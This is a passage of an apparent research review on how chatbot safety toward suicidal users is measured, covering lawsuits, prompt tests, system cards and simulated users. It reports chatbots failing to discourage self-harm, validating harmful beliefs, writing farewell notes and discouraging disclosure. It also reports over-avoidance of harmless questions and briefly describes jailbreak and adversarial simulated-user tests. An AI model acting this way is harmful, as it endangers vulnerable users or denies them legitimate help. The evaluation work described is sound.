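Even a sample of six people can reveal large differences between models. GPT-5.4 discouraged harm (to oneself or others) 41 percentage points more often than GPT-4o. When the researchers resampled the six people and their conversations, the 95% interval ran from 25 to 54 points, and the gap was at least 37 points whichever participant they removed. They tested all the models on the same histories, which is the paired comparison that Miller recommends. It would be reasonable to conclude that GPT-5.4 is better than GPT-4o at discouraging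 harm for people like these six.

Moore and colleagues also tested whether longer conversations make chatbots' replies worse. With 350 earlier messages added to the history, the share of GPT-5.4's replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Part of this rise could come from a change in the sample, because only points deep in a long conversation have 350 earlier messages to add. But in a regression that also accounted for how often the original chatbot had behaved the same way earlier, each extra 100 messages still lowered the share of replies that discouraged self-harm or harm to others by about four percentage points.

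The researchers could reliably remove names and other identifying details from 20 messages but not from hundreds, so they don't release the longer histories. Outsiders can use only the short ones, on which GPT-5.4 does better than on the long ones.

Replaying a recorded chat also cannot show how the user would have responded to a different reply. If a model answers well at message 12, it still gets the user's original message 13, which was a response to something else. The history may also contain a long run of bad replies that the model would never have written, which could make it look worse than it is. Other features of the method make models look better. When the researchers replayed the histories to GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, it behaved less harmfully than in the transcripts, partly because they had picked the histories for their harmful replies and a fresh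 attempt will usually be less extreme. The replays also lack the memory and hidden instructions of the real product. The researchers warn against treating a good score as proof that a model is clinically safe.

### Court filings and press reports

Lawsuits can reveal details of private chats that no company would publish. In the best-known case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died in April 2025 sued in San Francisco that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for design defects, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. These claims and the numbers that follow are one side's allegations.

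According to the plaintiffs' summary, *OpenAI Deliberately Removed Suicide Prevention Safeguards Twice Before Teen's Death* (2025), the boy had a few dozen chats a day with ChatGPT in January, and 1.6% of them contained self-harm language. By April he had 300 a day, and the share was 17%. The number of chats with self-harm language therefore rose from less than one a day to about 50. The Ash audit would most likely miss this trend because it samples conversations one at a time, and no single chat could show the increase.

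The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems had detected how severe the conversations were but that the chats continued, Fortune (2025) reports. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or flagged them for human review. If this is right, a study of the detector's sensitivity would have counted the case as a success, and finding the failure would have required measuring what the product did after detection.

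The filings also point to a gap in testing. PPC Land reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's own figures for GPT-4o, the model the boy used. The model identified self-harm content 100% of the time in single-prompt tests, but 73.5% of the time in longer dialogues. OpenAI published those figures in August 2025, four months after his death. According to the plaintiffs' summary, OpenAI acknowledged on the day they sued that its safeguards can degrade over a long exchange. The later result with 350 extra messages fits this, and shows how a case can suggest a weakness that researchers then measure.

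The right response is less clear. The plaintiffs object that in May 2024 OpenAI changed its guidelines from refusing to discuss self-harm to staying in the conversation. But a chatbot that ends the conversation may cut some users off from the only place where they talk about self-harm. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, reports on Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A study that relied on her therapist's assessment or interviews with her family would have missed those thoughts. Her case is a reason to study transcripts and to doubt any "true" risk label based on what patients tell clinicians.

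The number of lawsuits has grown quickly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three that week, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The count is not a reliable measure of how often chatbots fail. The eight state suits share the same lawyers and large identical passages, and make various accusations. Publicity or growth in chatbot use can also lead to more suits without any change in the failure rate.

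### What these cases can't establish

Case records show that a failure is possible and how it unfolded. Determining whether a chatbot contributed to a death also requires knowing what would have happened without it, which a single person's record rarely shows. According to *Raine v. OpenAI*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, OpenAI's defence is that Raine had experienced suicidal thoughts for years and had sought advice from several other sources. Even if that is true, the chatbot could still have pushed him further.

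A large number of cases doesn't by itself show that a chatbot raises the risk of suicide. At the US suicide rate of 13.7 per 100,000, about 137 of every million users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and many of them would have used it in their last weeks. If the chatbot raised the risk by 10%, there would be 14 more deaths, which is within the ordinary year-to-year variation of about 23 either way.

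Bad replies in the logs of people who died can't show on their own whether such replies are associated with death. Researchers would also need the logs of suicidal users who survived. Suppose 60 of 100 logs from people who died contain a reply discouraging the user from telling anyone. If 60% of survivors' logs also contain one, there is no association with death. If only 6% do, the association is very strong. Even then, it could arise because people who are more unwell have longer conversations and so receive more bad replies of every kind. The companies hold the survivors' logs, and lawsuits don't make them public.

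Courts and newspapers also have little reason to record cases in which a chatbot helped. If a chatbot persuades a suicidal person to call a friend and the crisis passes, there is no lawsuit to report. The plaintiffs' summary quotes an estimate by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide and later take their own lives. If that is roughly right, the publicly known cases are a tiny fraction of these deaths, and there is no comparable estimate of how many people chatbots have helped.

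### Users who say a chatbot helped

Surveys are the main source of evidence on benefits. Moore and colleagues cite one in which 24% of US adults reported using chatbots for mental health. If adults with serious thoughts of suicide did so at the same rate, that would be about 3.3 million people a year. But the survey only measures use, and people also use things that don't help them.

In the Replika survey mentioned earlier, which included a direct question about benefit, 3% of the students, or about 30 people, credited the chatbot with halting their suicidal ideation. Sampling error puts the figure between 2% and 4%, but as before, the choice of denominator matters, because the 3% is a share of all the students, including those who had never been suicidal and so couldn't give that answer. If 150 of the respondents had been suicidal (an invented number), the share of them who felt helped would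 be 20%.

A survey of Replika users is also less likely to include people who quit because the app upset them, and it certainly excludes anyone who died. Suicidal thoughts come and go, so someone who opens a chatbot at their worst moment will often feel better the next day whatever it says, and may credit the chatbot. The same doubt applies to the Ash user whose urge to self-injure went away. These people may still be right about what helped them, and 30 sincere reports are decent evidence that a chatbot can sometimes help a suicidal person. Like a set of lawsuits, though, they are poor evidence of how often it happens.

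How researchers recruit participants can largely determine what they find. Moore and colleagues advertised for volunteers for a study of whether chatbots "could unintentionally cause harm", and kept only logs with signs of delusion. The Replika survey recruited people who were using a companion chatbot. If a product had helped some suicidal users and harmed others, both studies could recruit from its users, and their results would not show which group was larger.

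## Tests with fixed prompts and scripts

Audits, donated chats and lawsuits all depend on records of suicidal people using chatbots, which someone must agree or be forced to share. Researchers can work without these records by writing the messages themselves, sending them to a chatbot and grading the replies. This puts nobody at risk and can produce thousands of crisis conversations in a few days. But the conversations are only as varied as the messages, and many tests use few messages.

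### Thirty questions, thousands of answers

One widely used set of prompts comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Ryan McBain, lead author of the WildChat study, and his colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide, ranging from requests for statistics to requests for dangerous information. In Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?*, McBain explains that 13 clinical psychologists and psychiatrists rated how risky it would be to answer each question. The team then asked each of three chatbots every question 100 times, which produced the 9,000 answers from 2025 in the review by Elbarbary and colleagues. At the time, Gemini rarely answered even the harmless questions.

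Stamatis and colleagues repeated the test with Ash and six newer general-purpose models, which gave 21,000 answers. An LLM judge decided whether each reply answered the question directly or steered the user elsewhere. The table shows the share of direct answers by the clinicians' risk rating:

| Model | Very high (6 questions) | High (5) | Medium (10) | Low (5) | Very low (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
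| GPT-5 | 0% | 33.6% | 61.9% | 89.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 13.7% | 78.8% | 68.7% | 93.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 56.2% | 66.1% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 2.4% | 19.4% | 68.6% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 12.8% | 64.6% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | 15.6% | 54.8% | 35.8% |
| Ash | 0.2% | 0% | 18.3% | 26.6% | 5.3% |

GPT-5.1 stands out in the first column because it directly answered 82 of 600 very-high-risk requests, but 81 of those answers were to the same question. If the RAND team had left that question out, GPT-5.1 would have looked as safe as the others. GPT-5's 33.6% in the high-risk class is also an average over five questions, which it answered 0%, 7%, 41%, 41% and 79% of the time. Five other questions of similar risk could easily have given a rate of 10% or 60%.

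Across all 30 questions, the correlation between GPT-5's answers to the same question (ρ) is about 0.75. Adjusting for this correlation with the design effect, its 3,000 answers carry about as much information as 40 independent ones. Part of the correlation is intended, because the questions were meant to differ in risk. The paper's significance tests still pool all 3,000 answers as if they were independent.

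Large differences remain after the correction. GPT-5 answered directly 43 percentage points more often than Ash. The 95% interval for that gap is roughly 28 to 59 points when each question is counted only once, so Ash really is less direct on questions like these.

It is less clear that Ash is safer. In the medium-risk class, all of Ash's direct answers were to two questions that ask for advice about suicidal thoughts, which most people would want a chatbot to answer. It never directly answered the other eight, most of which concern access to means. Gemini 3 Flash had a statistically significantly lower rate of direct answers in this class because it gave such advice less often. A class average that combines desirable and undesirable answers doesn't show which chatbot is safer.

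Ash also gave a direct answer only 25% of the time when asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, compared with 84% to 100% for the three GPT models. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that directness doesn't by itself measure safety, and that low directness on harmless questions could be indiscriminate avoidance.

The paper also replicates a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which has ten prompts about suicide and self-harm. In 100 runs of each prompt, Ash gave harmful replies 0.4% of the time and GPT-5 12%. After a short follow-up message that offered an innocent reason for the request, Ash's rate was 10% and GPT-5's was 13%. A rate of 10% could mean that a model responds harmfully to every prompt one time in ten, or to one prompt every time and never to the others. A developer would need to fix very different things in the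 two cases.

### Grading the replies

In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested five models on far more messages, 2,046 in all, and collected three replies to each message from each model. If replies to the same message were as strongly correlated as GPT-5's answers to the RAND questions, the 6,138 replies from each model would carry about as much information as 2,500 independent replies, compared with 40 for the RAND questions.

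An LLM judge rated every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), following a protocol designed by psychologists, practitioners and people with lived experience. Harmful replies were very rare for GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, and much more common for GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast. Inappropriate and harmful replies were a particular problem in the suicidal ideation and self-harm categories. All five models handled indirect signs of risk poorly and tended to give formulaic replies that didn't fit what the user had written.

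Errors from earlier steps carry over into these ratings. The judge was given the crisis category that GPT-4o mini had assigned to each message, so if GPT-4o mini misclassified a veiled suicidal message as an ordinary one, the judge started from the wrong category. One of the two measures used to check the judge against human experts also counted ratings one point apart as agreement, so rating every harmful reply one point too high would not lower the judge's score on that measure.

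The standard for judging replies matters as much as the messages sent to the chatbot. In a 2025 study by Pichowicz and colleagues, which Elbarbary and colleagues summarise, none of 29 commercial mental-health chatbots responded adequately to a suicidal crisis. If the 29 were a random sample of such products, up to about 10% of all of them could still be adequate. The result is a useful warning to buyers, but it can't show which product is least bad, because all 29 got the same grade.

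A test made up only of acute cases has the opposite weakness, because a model can do well by treating every case as an emergency. The review also describes a comparison in which GPT-4o recommended hospital for every fictional veteran, however urgent the case. It would have had a perfect record on the most urgent cases alone. A good set of prompts therefore needs to include people in less danger or none, as well as people in acute danger.

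### The same questions in an app

Most of these tests send prompts through an application programming interface (API), which software developers use to connect to a model, and so leave out any hidden instructions, filters and crisis banners in the consumer app. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference. In March 2026 they asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama each RAND question 100 times through the API and 100 times through the app, collecting 30,000 answers.

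The models answered directly 77.4% of the time through the API and 62.2% in the consumer versions. The rates were 24.8% and 4.6% for very-high-risk questions, and 80.1% and 48.4% for high-risk questions. Gemini was an exception, answering directly more often overall in its consumer version (76.7%) than through the API (71.0%).

An API test can therefore make a consumer product look more dangerous than it is. The API result still matters to people who use products other companies have built on the model. Cantor and colleagues give the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts to a video game character when the game's developer never planned for a crisis. They expect products with their own instructions to have rates between these two.

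The study also shows how hard it is to compare results across papers. Stamatis and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash answered the 30 questions directly 22% of the time, while Cantor and colleagues found 71% for the preview version of the same model. Both teams used the API with no hidden instructions and the same randomness setting. The model version may account for some of the gap, but the teams also used different LLM judges with different instructions, which could well explain most of it. Human raters agreed with Cantor and colleagues' judge on 289 of 300 answers. This supports their own definition of a direct answer but doesn't make their rates comparable with those in other papers.

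### When every chatbot passes

Two of the four tests that Stamatis and colleagues replicated no longer distinguish between the models. One consists of plainly unsafe requests, to which Ash and all six comparison models responded appropriately nearly every time. Researchers call such a test saturated. The other is a jailbreak test, in which the user tries over several messages to persuade the model to ignore its safeguards. The models again did almost perfectly in about 10,000 runs, but those runs repeat two scenarios, one about suicide and one about self-harm. Even if neither scenario had produced a failure, two independent cases would leave an upper confidence bound of 78% on the failure rate.

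When nearly all models score close to the maximum on a test, they may have solved the problem, or the test may stop before the difficult part. The study by Nepal and colleagues illustrates the second possibility most clearly. If it had ended with each chatbot's first reply, it would have reported the 99.7% referral rate mentioned earlier and almost no difference among the 17 chatbots.

Two clinical psychologists on the team wrote 15 opening messages, five for each of three degrees of severity: a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, and a stated intent to act. Each chatbot received each opening ten times. The script then had three stages:

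1. The user disclosed suicidal thoughts, and repeated the disclosure in other words if the chatbot didn't refer them to anyone. All 2,550 conversations reached a referral.
2. The user declined, with the first of ten prepared refusals. Each further refusal followed only if the chatbot had recommended outside help again.
3. The user asked to talk about something else and sent ten lines about medieval history, whatever the chatbot replied.

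The main measure was persistence, the number of refusals after which the chatbot was still recommending outside help. The chatbots' averages ranged from 0.01 to 9.94, almost the entire possible range. Every chatbot passed the test without a refusal, but adding one was enough to separate them sharply. With eight of the 17, a single refusal ended the referrals at least half of the time, while 27.4% of all conversations still contained a referral after the tenth.

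Persistence alone doesn't show which chatbot handled the conversation best, as a few of the 17 illustrate:

| Chatbot | Still referring after 10 refusals | Referred again after the change of subject | Asked about safety (share of replies to refusals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 54.7% | 99.2% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 34.0% | 98.4% |
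| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 1.3% | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 76.0% | 100% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the least persistent chatbot, but in three-quarters of its conversations it brought up outside help again after the user had moved on. DeepSeek V4 Pro almost never did this. Both rank near the bottom for persistence, although a user would have had quite different experiences with them.

Only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help (2.0%) asked what was keeping the user from accepting it, which is a central step in the training that teaches laypeople to persuade a suicidal person to accept help. Chatbots that stopped referring sooner tended to present themselves more often as the user's source of support (rank correlation −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). The correlation was still −0.74 when the researchers compared only the replies to the first refusal. This check was needed because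 a chatbot that stopped referring immediately had one reply to a refusal per conversation, while a persistent one had ten.

The chatbots responded to severity, but not strongly. On average, they kept repeating the referral through 3.0 refusals after a passive wish to be dead and 4.3 after a stated intent to act. Severity had a larger effect on whether they returned to the referral after the change of subject. They did so in 40.0% of conversations with a passive wish to be dead and 68.4% of those with a stated intent to act.

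In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare consecutive versions of a chatbot, the newer one persisted less. Persistence dropped by about half in the two OpenAI lines. The two Claude lines were already close to zero, and one Gemini line fell slightly from near the maximum. A developer that tested only first replies would not have seen these changes.

But the result depends heavily on a few sentences. In all 2,550 conversations, the user first refuses in the same words, politely saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. For the eight chatbots that usually gave up at that point, measured persistence mostly reflects how they respond to that sentence. Someone who refused because a helpline had treated them badly, or because they feared the police would come, might get a very different reply.

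The results also depend on how replies were counted. The researchers counted a passing reminder that a helpline exists as a referral, just like an urgent plea to call one. They also left 407 blank replies out of their content analysis, 358 of them from one model, GLM 5.3. This is reasonable because a blank reply has no content to analyse, but a person in crisis would consider getting no answer a failure.

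### Tests in company system cards

AI companies run prompt tests of their own and publish some results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the ChatGPT models released in August, gives these shares of acceptable replies on self-harm:

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult conversations | 93.7% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
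| Difficult conversations, standards for under-18s | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Extended conversations with simulated users | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

OpenAI built the tests around hard conversations, in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal replies, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. It also ran the models without the product's other safeguards. OpenAI describes the first row as showing no statistically significant difference, but the tables give neither the number of cases nor confidence intervals, so a reader can't tell how large a difference the test could have missed. A score of 93.4% would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points with 1,000 independent cases and about 5 points with 100.

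The last row shows the same pattern as the refusal study. GPT-5.6 Sol looks the same as its predecessor on single replies, but in extended conversations 9.9% of its messages were unacceptable, up from 3.3% for its predecessor. OpenAI reports this as a statistically significant regression. It saw no matching increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users, and was still investigating why. Both results could be correct, because a model can get worse in the hardest conversations without changing the overall average much.

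Testing on past failures also favors new models over the older ones that produced those failures. Suppose two models each fail in 5% of crisis conversations, but in different ones. On a test set made from the first model's failures, the second would look far better. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in the extended conversations despite any such advantage, which is a reason to take the decline seriously.

Scores also differ between tests of the same thing. When OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025, The Decoder reported that the share of suicide-related replies that met the company's standards had risen from 77% to 91%. OpenAI's system card for the update shows a rise from 87.4% to 93.3% on messages that express an intent to self-harm. Failures fell by about 61% on the first test and 47% on the second, while OpenAI estimated from real traffic that they fell by 65%.

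OpenAI has shown that it can publish sample sizes and error bars. The October 2025 post that gave the 65% estimate also described a mental-health test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations and an expert comparison with a sample of 677. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes 95% intervals for jailbreak tests on biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. The same card describes a more realistic kind of self-harm test, in which the user's intent is typically clear only from the conversation as a whole. OpenAI reports significant gains for GPT-6 Astra on these conversations.

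Anthropic's results show why it matters whether a test covers the model alone or the whole app. In a December 2025 post, Anthropic explained that it runs its suicide and self-harm tests without the hidden instructions Claude has in the app, to get a clearer view of the model itself. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the company reported some regressions in how the model responded to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to those instructions had largely fixed them. For the next version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) again reports that the app's instructions improved the handling of harmful requests in general. These improvements help people who use Anthropic's own app, but may not help users of other products built on the same model unless the developers write similar instructions.

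### Whose words are in the test?

Written prompts have advantages over data from users. At Ash's base rate, Nepal and colleagues would have needed about 255,000 random conversations to find as many crisis conversations as they scripted. They also ran the same script on six models released during the study, within weeks of each release. Identical messages allow paired comparisons, and researchers can publish every prompt so others can repeat the test or object to it.

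The main limit of these tests is that they include only prompts that researchers thought to write. Confidence intervals don't account for the messages they didn't think of. Only two of RAND's 30 questions read as if the person asking might be suicidal, and the rest are requests for facts or for help with someone else, or questions about means, so the test is mostly about access to information. McBain points out that a disclosure of suicidal thoughts followed by questions about means should raise more concern than any of those messages alone, but a test of separate questions can't capture this.

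The openings in the refusal study are closer to a crisis conversation, but all 15 are short, explicit and in English, and psychologists adapted them from a clinical interview. Chatbots should recognise them easily. Nothing in the script resembles the Ash user's private code, or a teenager bringing up suicide after weeks of talking about school. Prompts from other writers, including people who have been suicidal, would improve the test more than further openings in the same style.

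Company test sets based on real conversations avoid part of this problem, since the original material came from users. But outsiders can't read these test sets, and they don't show how often users encounter failures either, because the companies chose difficult conversations.

Fixed prompts seem best suited to showing that a chatbot fails at something specific and to checking whether a new version still does. They are much weaker evidence that suicidal users in general are safe. A script also can't respond to a good question. In the refusal study, chatbots rarely asked the user what made it hard to seek help, and when one did, the user's next message was just the next line of the script.

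## Simulated suicidal users

In a simulation, each message from the user depends on what the chatbot has just written. Researchers describe a suicidal person to a language model, the model plays that person, and the chatbot under test answers as it would answer anyone else. People can also play the part, but models are much cheaper. Simulation overcomes the main limit of scripted refusals, but it adds a second language model to the test, and that model may not write the way a suicidal person would.

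### From persona to score

VERA-MH, an open-source test developed at the mental-health company Spring Health, follows the usual steps:

1. Clinicians write a persona, which gives the user's age, background and symptoms, a level of suicide risk (none, low, high or immediate) and a disclosure style, from open to guarded.
2. A language model receives the persona as its instructions and starts a conversation with the chatbot.
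3. The chatbot replies, the model reads the reply and writes the person's next message, and so on for up to 20 turns or 4,000 words.
4. An LLM judge scores the finished conversation on whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and kept within the limits of what an AI should do.

The chatbot's behaviour on each of the five points is rated as best practice, suboptimal or having high potential for harm. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked an early version of the test against human clinicians. Three models played each of ten personas once with each of three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro), which gave 90 conversations. In one conversation, the model refused to play its persona.

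### Do raters agree on the scores?

Three clinicians from a team of six independently rated each conversation. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Agreement between the LLM judge, GPT-4o, and the clinicians' majority view was slightly higher, at 0.81. Three other judge models scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

Those are good figures for this field. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a simulation called SIM-VAIL, reports much lower ones. In that study, 27 doctors rated single exchanges from 1 (safe) to 10 (clearly harmful). The correlation between two doctors' ratings of the same exchange was only 0.41, and between a doctor's and the judge's it was 0.49. The two studies use different measures, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The raters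 also differed, since Bentley and colleagues' had trained on a detailed rubric and all worked for Spring Health, while the SIM-VAIL doctors were strangers recruited online. Bentley and colleagues accept that a shared employer may have inflated the agreement.

Good overall agreement can also hide errors about the worst replies. The clinicians' majority rating was "high potential for harm" in 106 cases, and the four judges gave the same rating in 77% to 85% of them. When clinicians disagreed with each other, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". This can happen because a single item on the form can move a rating from one extreme to the other.

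Some studies check less than this. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, a test of companion apps and general chatbots, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked six experts whether they agreed with the definitions in the scoring rubric. The experts mostly agreed, which supports the categories but can't show whether the judge, GPT-5.4, applied them correctly to the 960 transcripts.

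### Why agreement doesn't make the users realistic

Clinicians and a judge can agree perfectly on how a chatbot behaved in a conversation that no suicidal person would have had, because both are assessing only the chatbot's behavior in the same text. The VERA-MH data are consistent with this, since the judge agreed with the clinicians about equally well whether or not the clinicians had found the simulated user realistic.

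Bentley and colleagues therefore also asked the clinicians what risk level and disclosure style they saw in each conversation, and compared their answers with the persona. They left out the answers of one rater who had helped write the personas.

| What the persona specified | Ratings that matched | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide risk (four levels) | 149 of 208 | 71.6% |
| Disclosure style (three levels) | 65 of 178 | 36.5% |

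The three disclosure styles were spread evenly over the personas, so a third of the ratings would match even if the disclosure instruction had no effect. The researchers point out that 78% of the mismatches were only one level off, but given how the clinicians' ratings were distributed, about 73% of mismatches would be one level off by chance. The models seem to have followed the instruction about risk reasonably well, while the one about disclosure seems to have had little or no effect.

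This is a serious problem because guarded users are the hardest test for a chatbot. Clinicians recorded a failure to notice possible risk in only 4 of 270 ratings, but a failure to ask the user directly about suicidal thoughts or safety in 144. The chatbots may be very good at noticing hints, or the simulated users may rarely have given hints that were hard to notice. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

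When the clinicians' judgment of risk differed from the level specified in the persona, it was nearly always lower (53 of 59 mismatches). A model trained to be careful about suicide may tone down the person it is playing, or it may have played a guarded person well, so that the risk didn't show. An evaluator would also have trouble seeing the risk in a real user who was guarded.

The clinicians rated the simulated users an average of 3.4 out of 5 for how realistically they presented as people with mental-health problems, and 2.9 for how they communicated. The clinicians complained mainly about repetition. Bentley and colleagues have since changed the simulation so that the model retains the user's earlier statements, which seems to have helped.

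SIM-VAIL's simulated users did better, averaging 4.15 out of 5, and the doctors called only 1% of the messages clearly artificial. But the doctors judged each message on its own, by whether they could imagine a real person writing it to a chatbot. This method can't detect repetition or missing kinds of user, because a thousand messages can each be plausible and still all come from much the same sort of person. It is also unclear how much the doctors knew about the subject. Of the ten who gave a specialty or described themselves as non-specialists, none was a psychiatrist, and the other 17 didn't answer. Even an experienced psychiatrist has mostly met suicidal people in person and may have read very few of their chats.

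### Users with orders to cause a failure

SIM-VAIL builds 30 user profiles by combining five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as validation of a harmful belief or permission for something risky. It ran each profile three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of at most ten turns.

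Suicidal ideation isn't one of the five vulnerabilities. It can come up, especially with depressed users, and the judge scores the chatbot's response to self-harm as one of 13 items. But only 162 of the 810 conversations involve a user with depression, and they come from six profiles. The study's evidence about suicidal users is therefore much narrower than its evidence about mental health in general.

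The simulated user, normally played by Claude Sonnet 4.5, is told to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a safety failure. Weilnhammer and colleagues say that the profiles are for stress-testing and that nobody has calibrated them on real patients. They interpret the results as a "risk floor", meaning that the real risk is unlikely to be lower.

The simulated results do seem to be a floor for the kinds of failure. A chatbot that glorified a depressed user's suffering in the simulation is capable of doing so, and there are surely other failures the 30 profiles didn't uncover. But the word "floor" is misleading for the frequency of failure. Most depressed people aren't trying to make a chatbot misbehave, so the rate among ordinary users could be higher or lower than in the simulation.

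In one experiment within the study, the researchers replaced a clearly worrying chatbot reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning for at least five turns, but the simulated users changed much less. The *Peer Review File* published with the study reports that the score for how hard they escalated fell by 0.12 points, although the score for how challenged they seemed by the reply rose by 3.25. It also says that the simulated users' instructions make them keep pressing, and that a proper analysis would need realistic user simulators.

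A person who gets a good reply may calm down or leave. A simulated user that can do neither has less of an advantage over a script.

The results also depend on which models play the users and judge the conversations. Claude models did both in the original audit, so the researchers repeated the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. The chatbot's average score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.02, almost the lowest possible, to 1.9. That increase is nearly half the original gap between Sonnet 4.5 and the runner-up, GPT-5, which scored 3.02. The new score is still better than GPT-5's, but the two aren't directly comparable because different models played the users and judged the conversations.

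### What the simulations have found

Liao and colleagues, most of whom work for a Singapore government agency, tested eight chatbot products through their public interfaces, with the companies' own instructions in place. They wrote six personas, from a teenager to an elderly widow, each in one version with passive suicidal ideation and another with an explicit plan. Gemma 3 27B played every persona and had ten 20-turn conversations with each chatbot per version.

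The judge counted harmful behaviours of nine types, such as validating harmful beliefs or discouraging contact with other people. The table shows how many conversations contained at least five instances:

| Chatbot | Five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
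| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The 120 conversations behind each row come from only 12 persona versions. If conversations from the same version have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the 120 provide about as much statistical information as 22 independent ones. The gap between the companion apps and GPT-5.5 is still far too large to be chance. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 could be chance even if all 120 conversations were independent.

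Detecting a crisis did not guarantee a safe response. Grok detected the risk in 85% of its conversations and still had one of the highest rates of harm. When the simulated user had an explicit plan, the share of conversations with five or more harmful behaviours fell from 23.3% to 10.0% for GPT-5.5 but rose from 65% to 100% for Grok. Liao and colleagues caution that part of such a change could come from the judge, which may react more strongly to explicit content, or from the simulated user behaving differently.

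The largest study so far is by Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave. In August 2026 it reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users experiencing suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. According to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*, the study covered 77 model versions, or roughly 650 conversations per version. If Transluce divided these evenly among the three conditions, a little over 200 conversations per version would involve suicidal ideation.

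Transluce scored 14 behaviours. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* describes the results but doesn't give a rate for each behaviour. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But most were too willing to help with tasks such as creative writing about suicide or a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent. Replies were increasingly both helpful and harmful. For example, a model might recommend support and then write the requested text anyway. Such a reply would pass a test that only checks for crisis resources.

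### More conversations from the same personas

A simulation can produce any number of crisis conversations even though real ones are scarce, but it arguably adds no knowledge of how suicidal people write. If the researchers or the model misunderstand the person being simulated, every conversation repeats the error.

| Study | Conversations | User profiles | Conversations per profile |
|---|---|---|---|
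| Bentley and colleagues | 90 | 10 | 9 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 810 | 30 | 27 |
| Liao and colleagues | 960 | 12 | 80 |

An invented example shows why running more simulated conversations doesn't correct a biased estimate. Suppose a chatbot fails 5% of suicidal users who state their thoughts openly and 35% of those who only hint. Half of real suicidal users hint, so the true failure rate is 20%. In the simulation, only 30% of users hint, because the model playing them tends to spell things out, so the failure rate is 14%. With 100 independent conversations, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 21%, which just includes the true rate. With 10,000, it runs from 13.3% to 14.7%, which excludes it.

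Sometimes the instructions for a simulation exclude users at higher risk. *SimAI* (2026) generates simulated patients whose thoughts, feelings and behaviour influence each other through a network of symptoms. For patients with suicidal thoughts, the prompt adds a safety rule that these thoughts must stay passive and vague, with no intent, planning or method. The rule has good reasons behind it, but it keeps every simulated patient at the first of the five Columbia levels. Conversations with these patients, however many, therefore cannot show how a chatbot responds to someone with a plan.

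Other errors are harder to spot. Liao and colleagues set their personas in Singapore, and their language includes Singlish, the local colloquial variety of English. Mental-health practitioners reviewed the personas and prompts, but if Gemma writes unconvincing Singlish, the error could affect all 960 conversations. The researchers also chose a length of 20 turns because most conversations in their pilot tests had converged by about turn 15. Such early convergence may be specific to two language models talking to each other, since one conversation in the donated logs ran to thousands of messages.

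### What simulated users are good for

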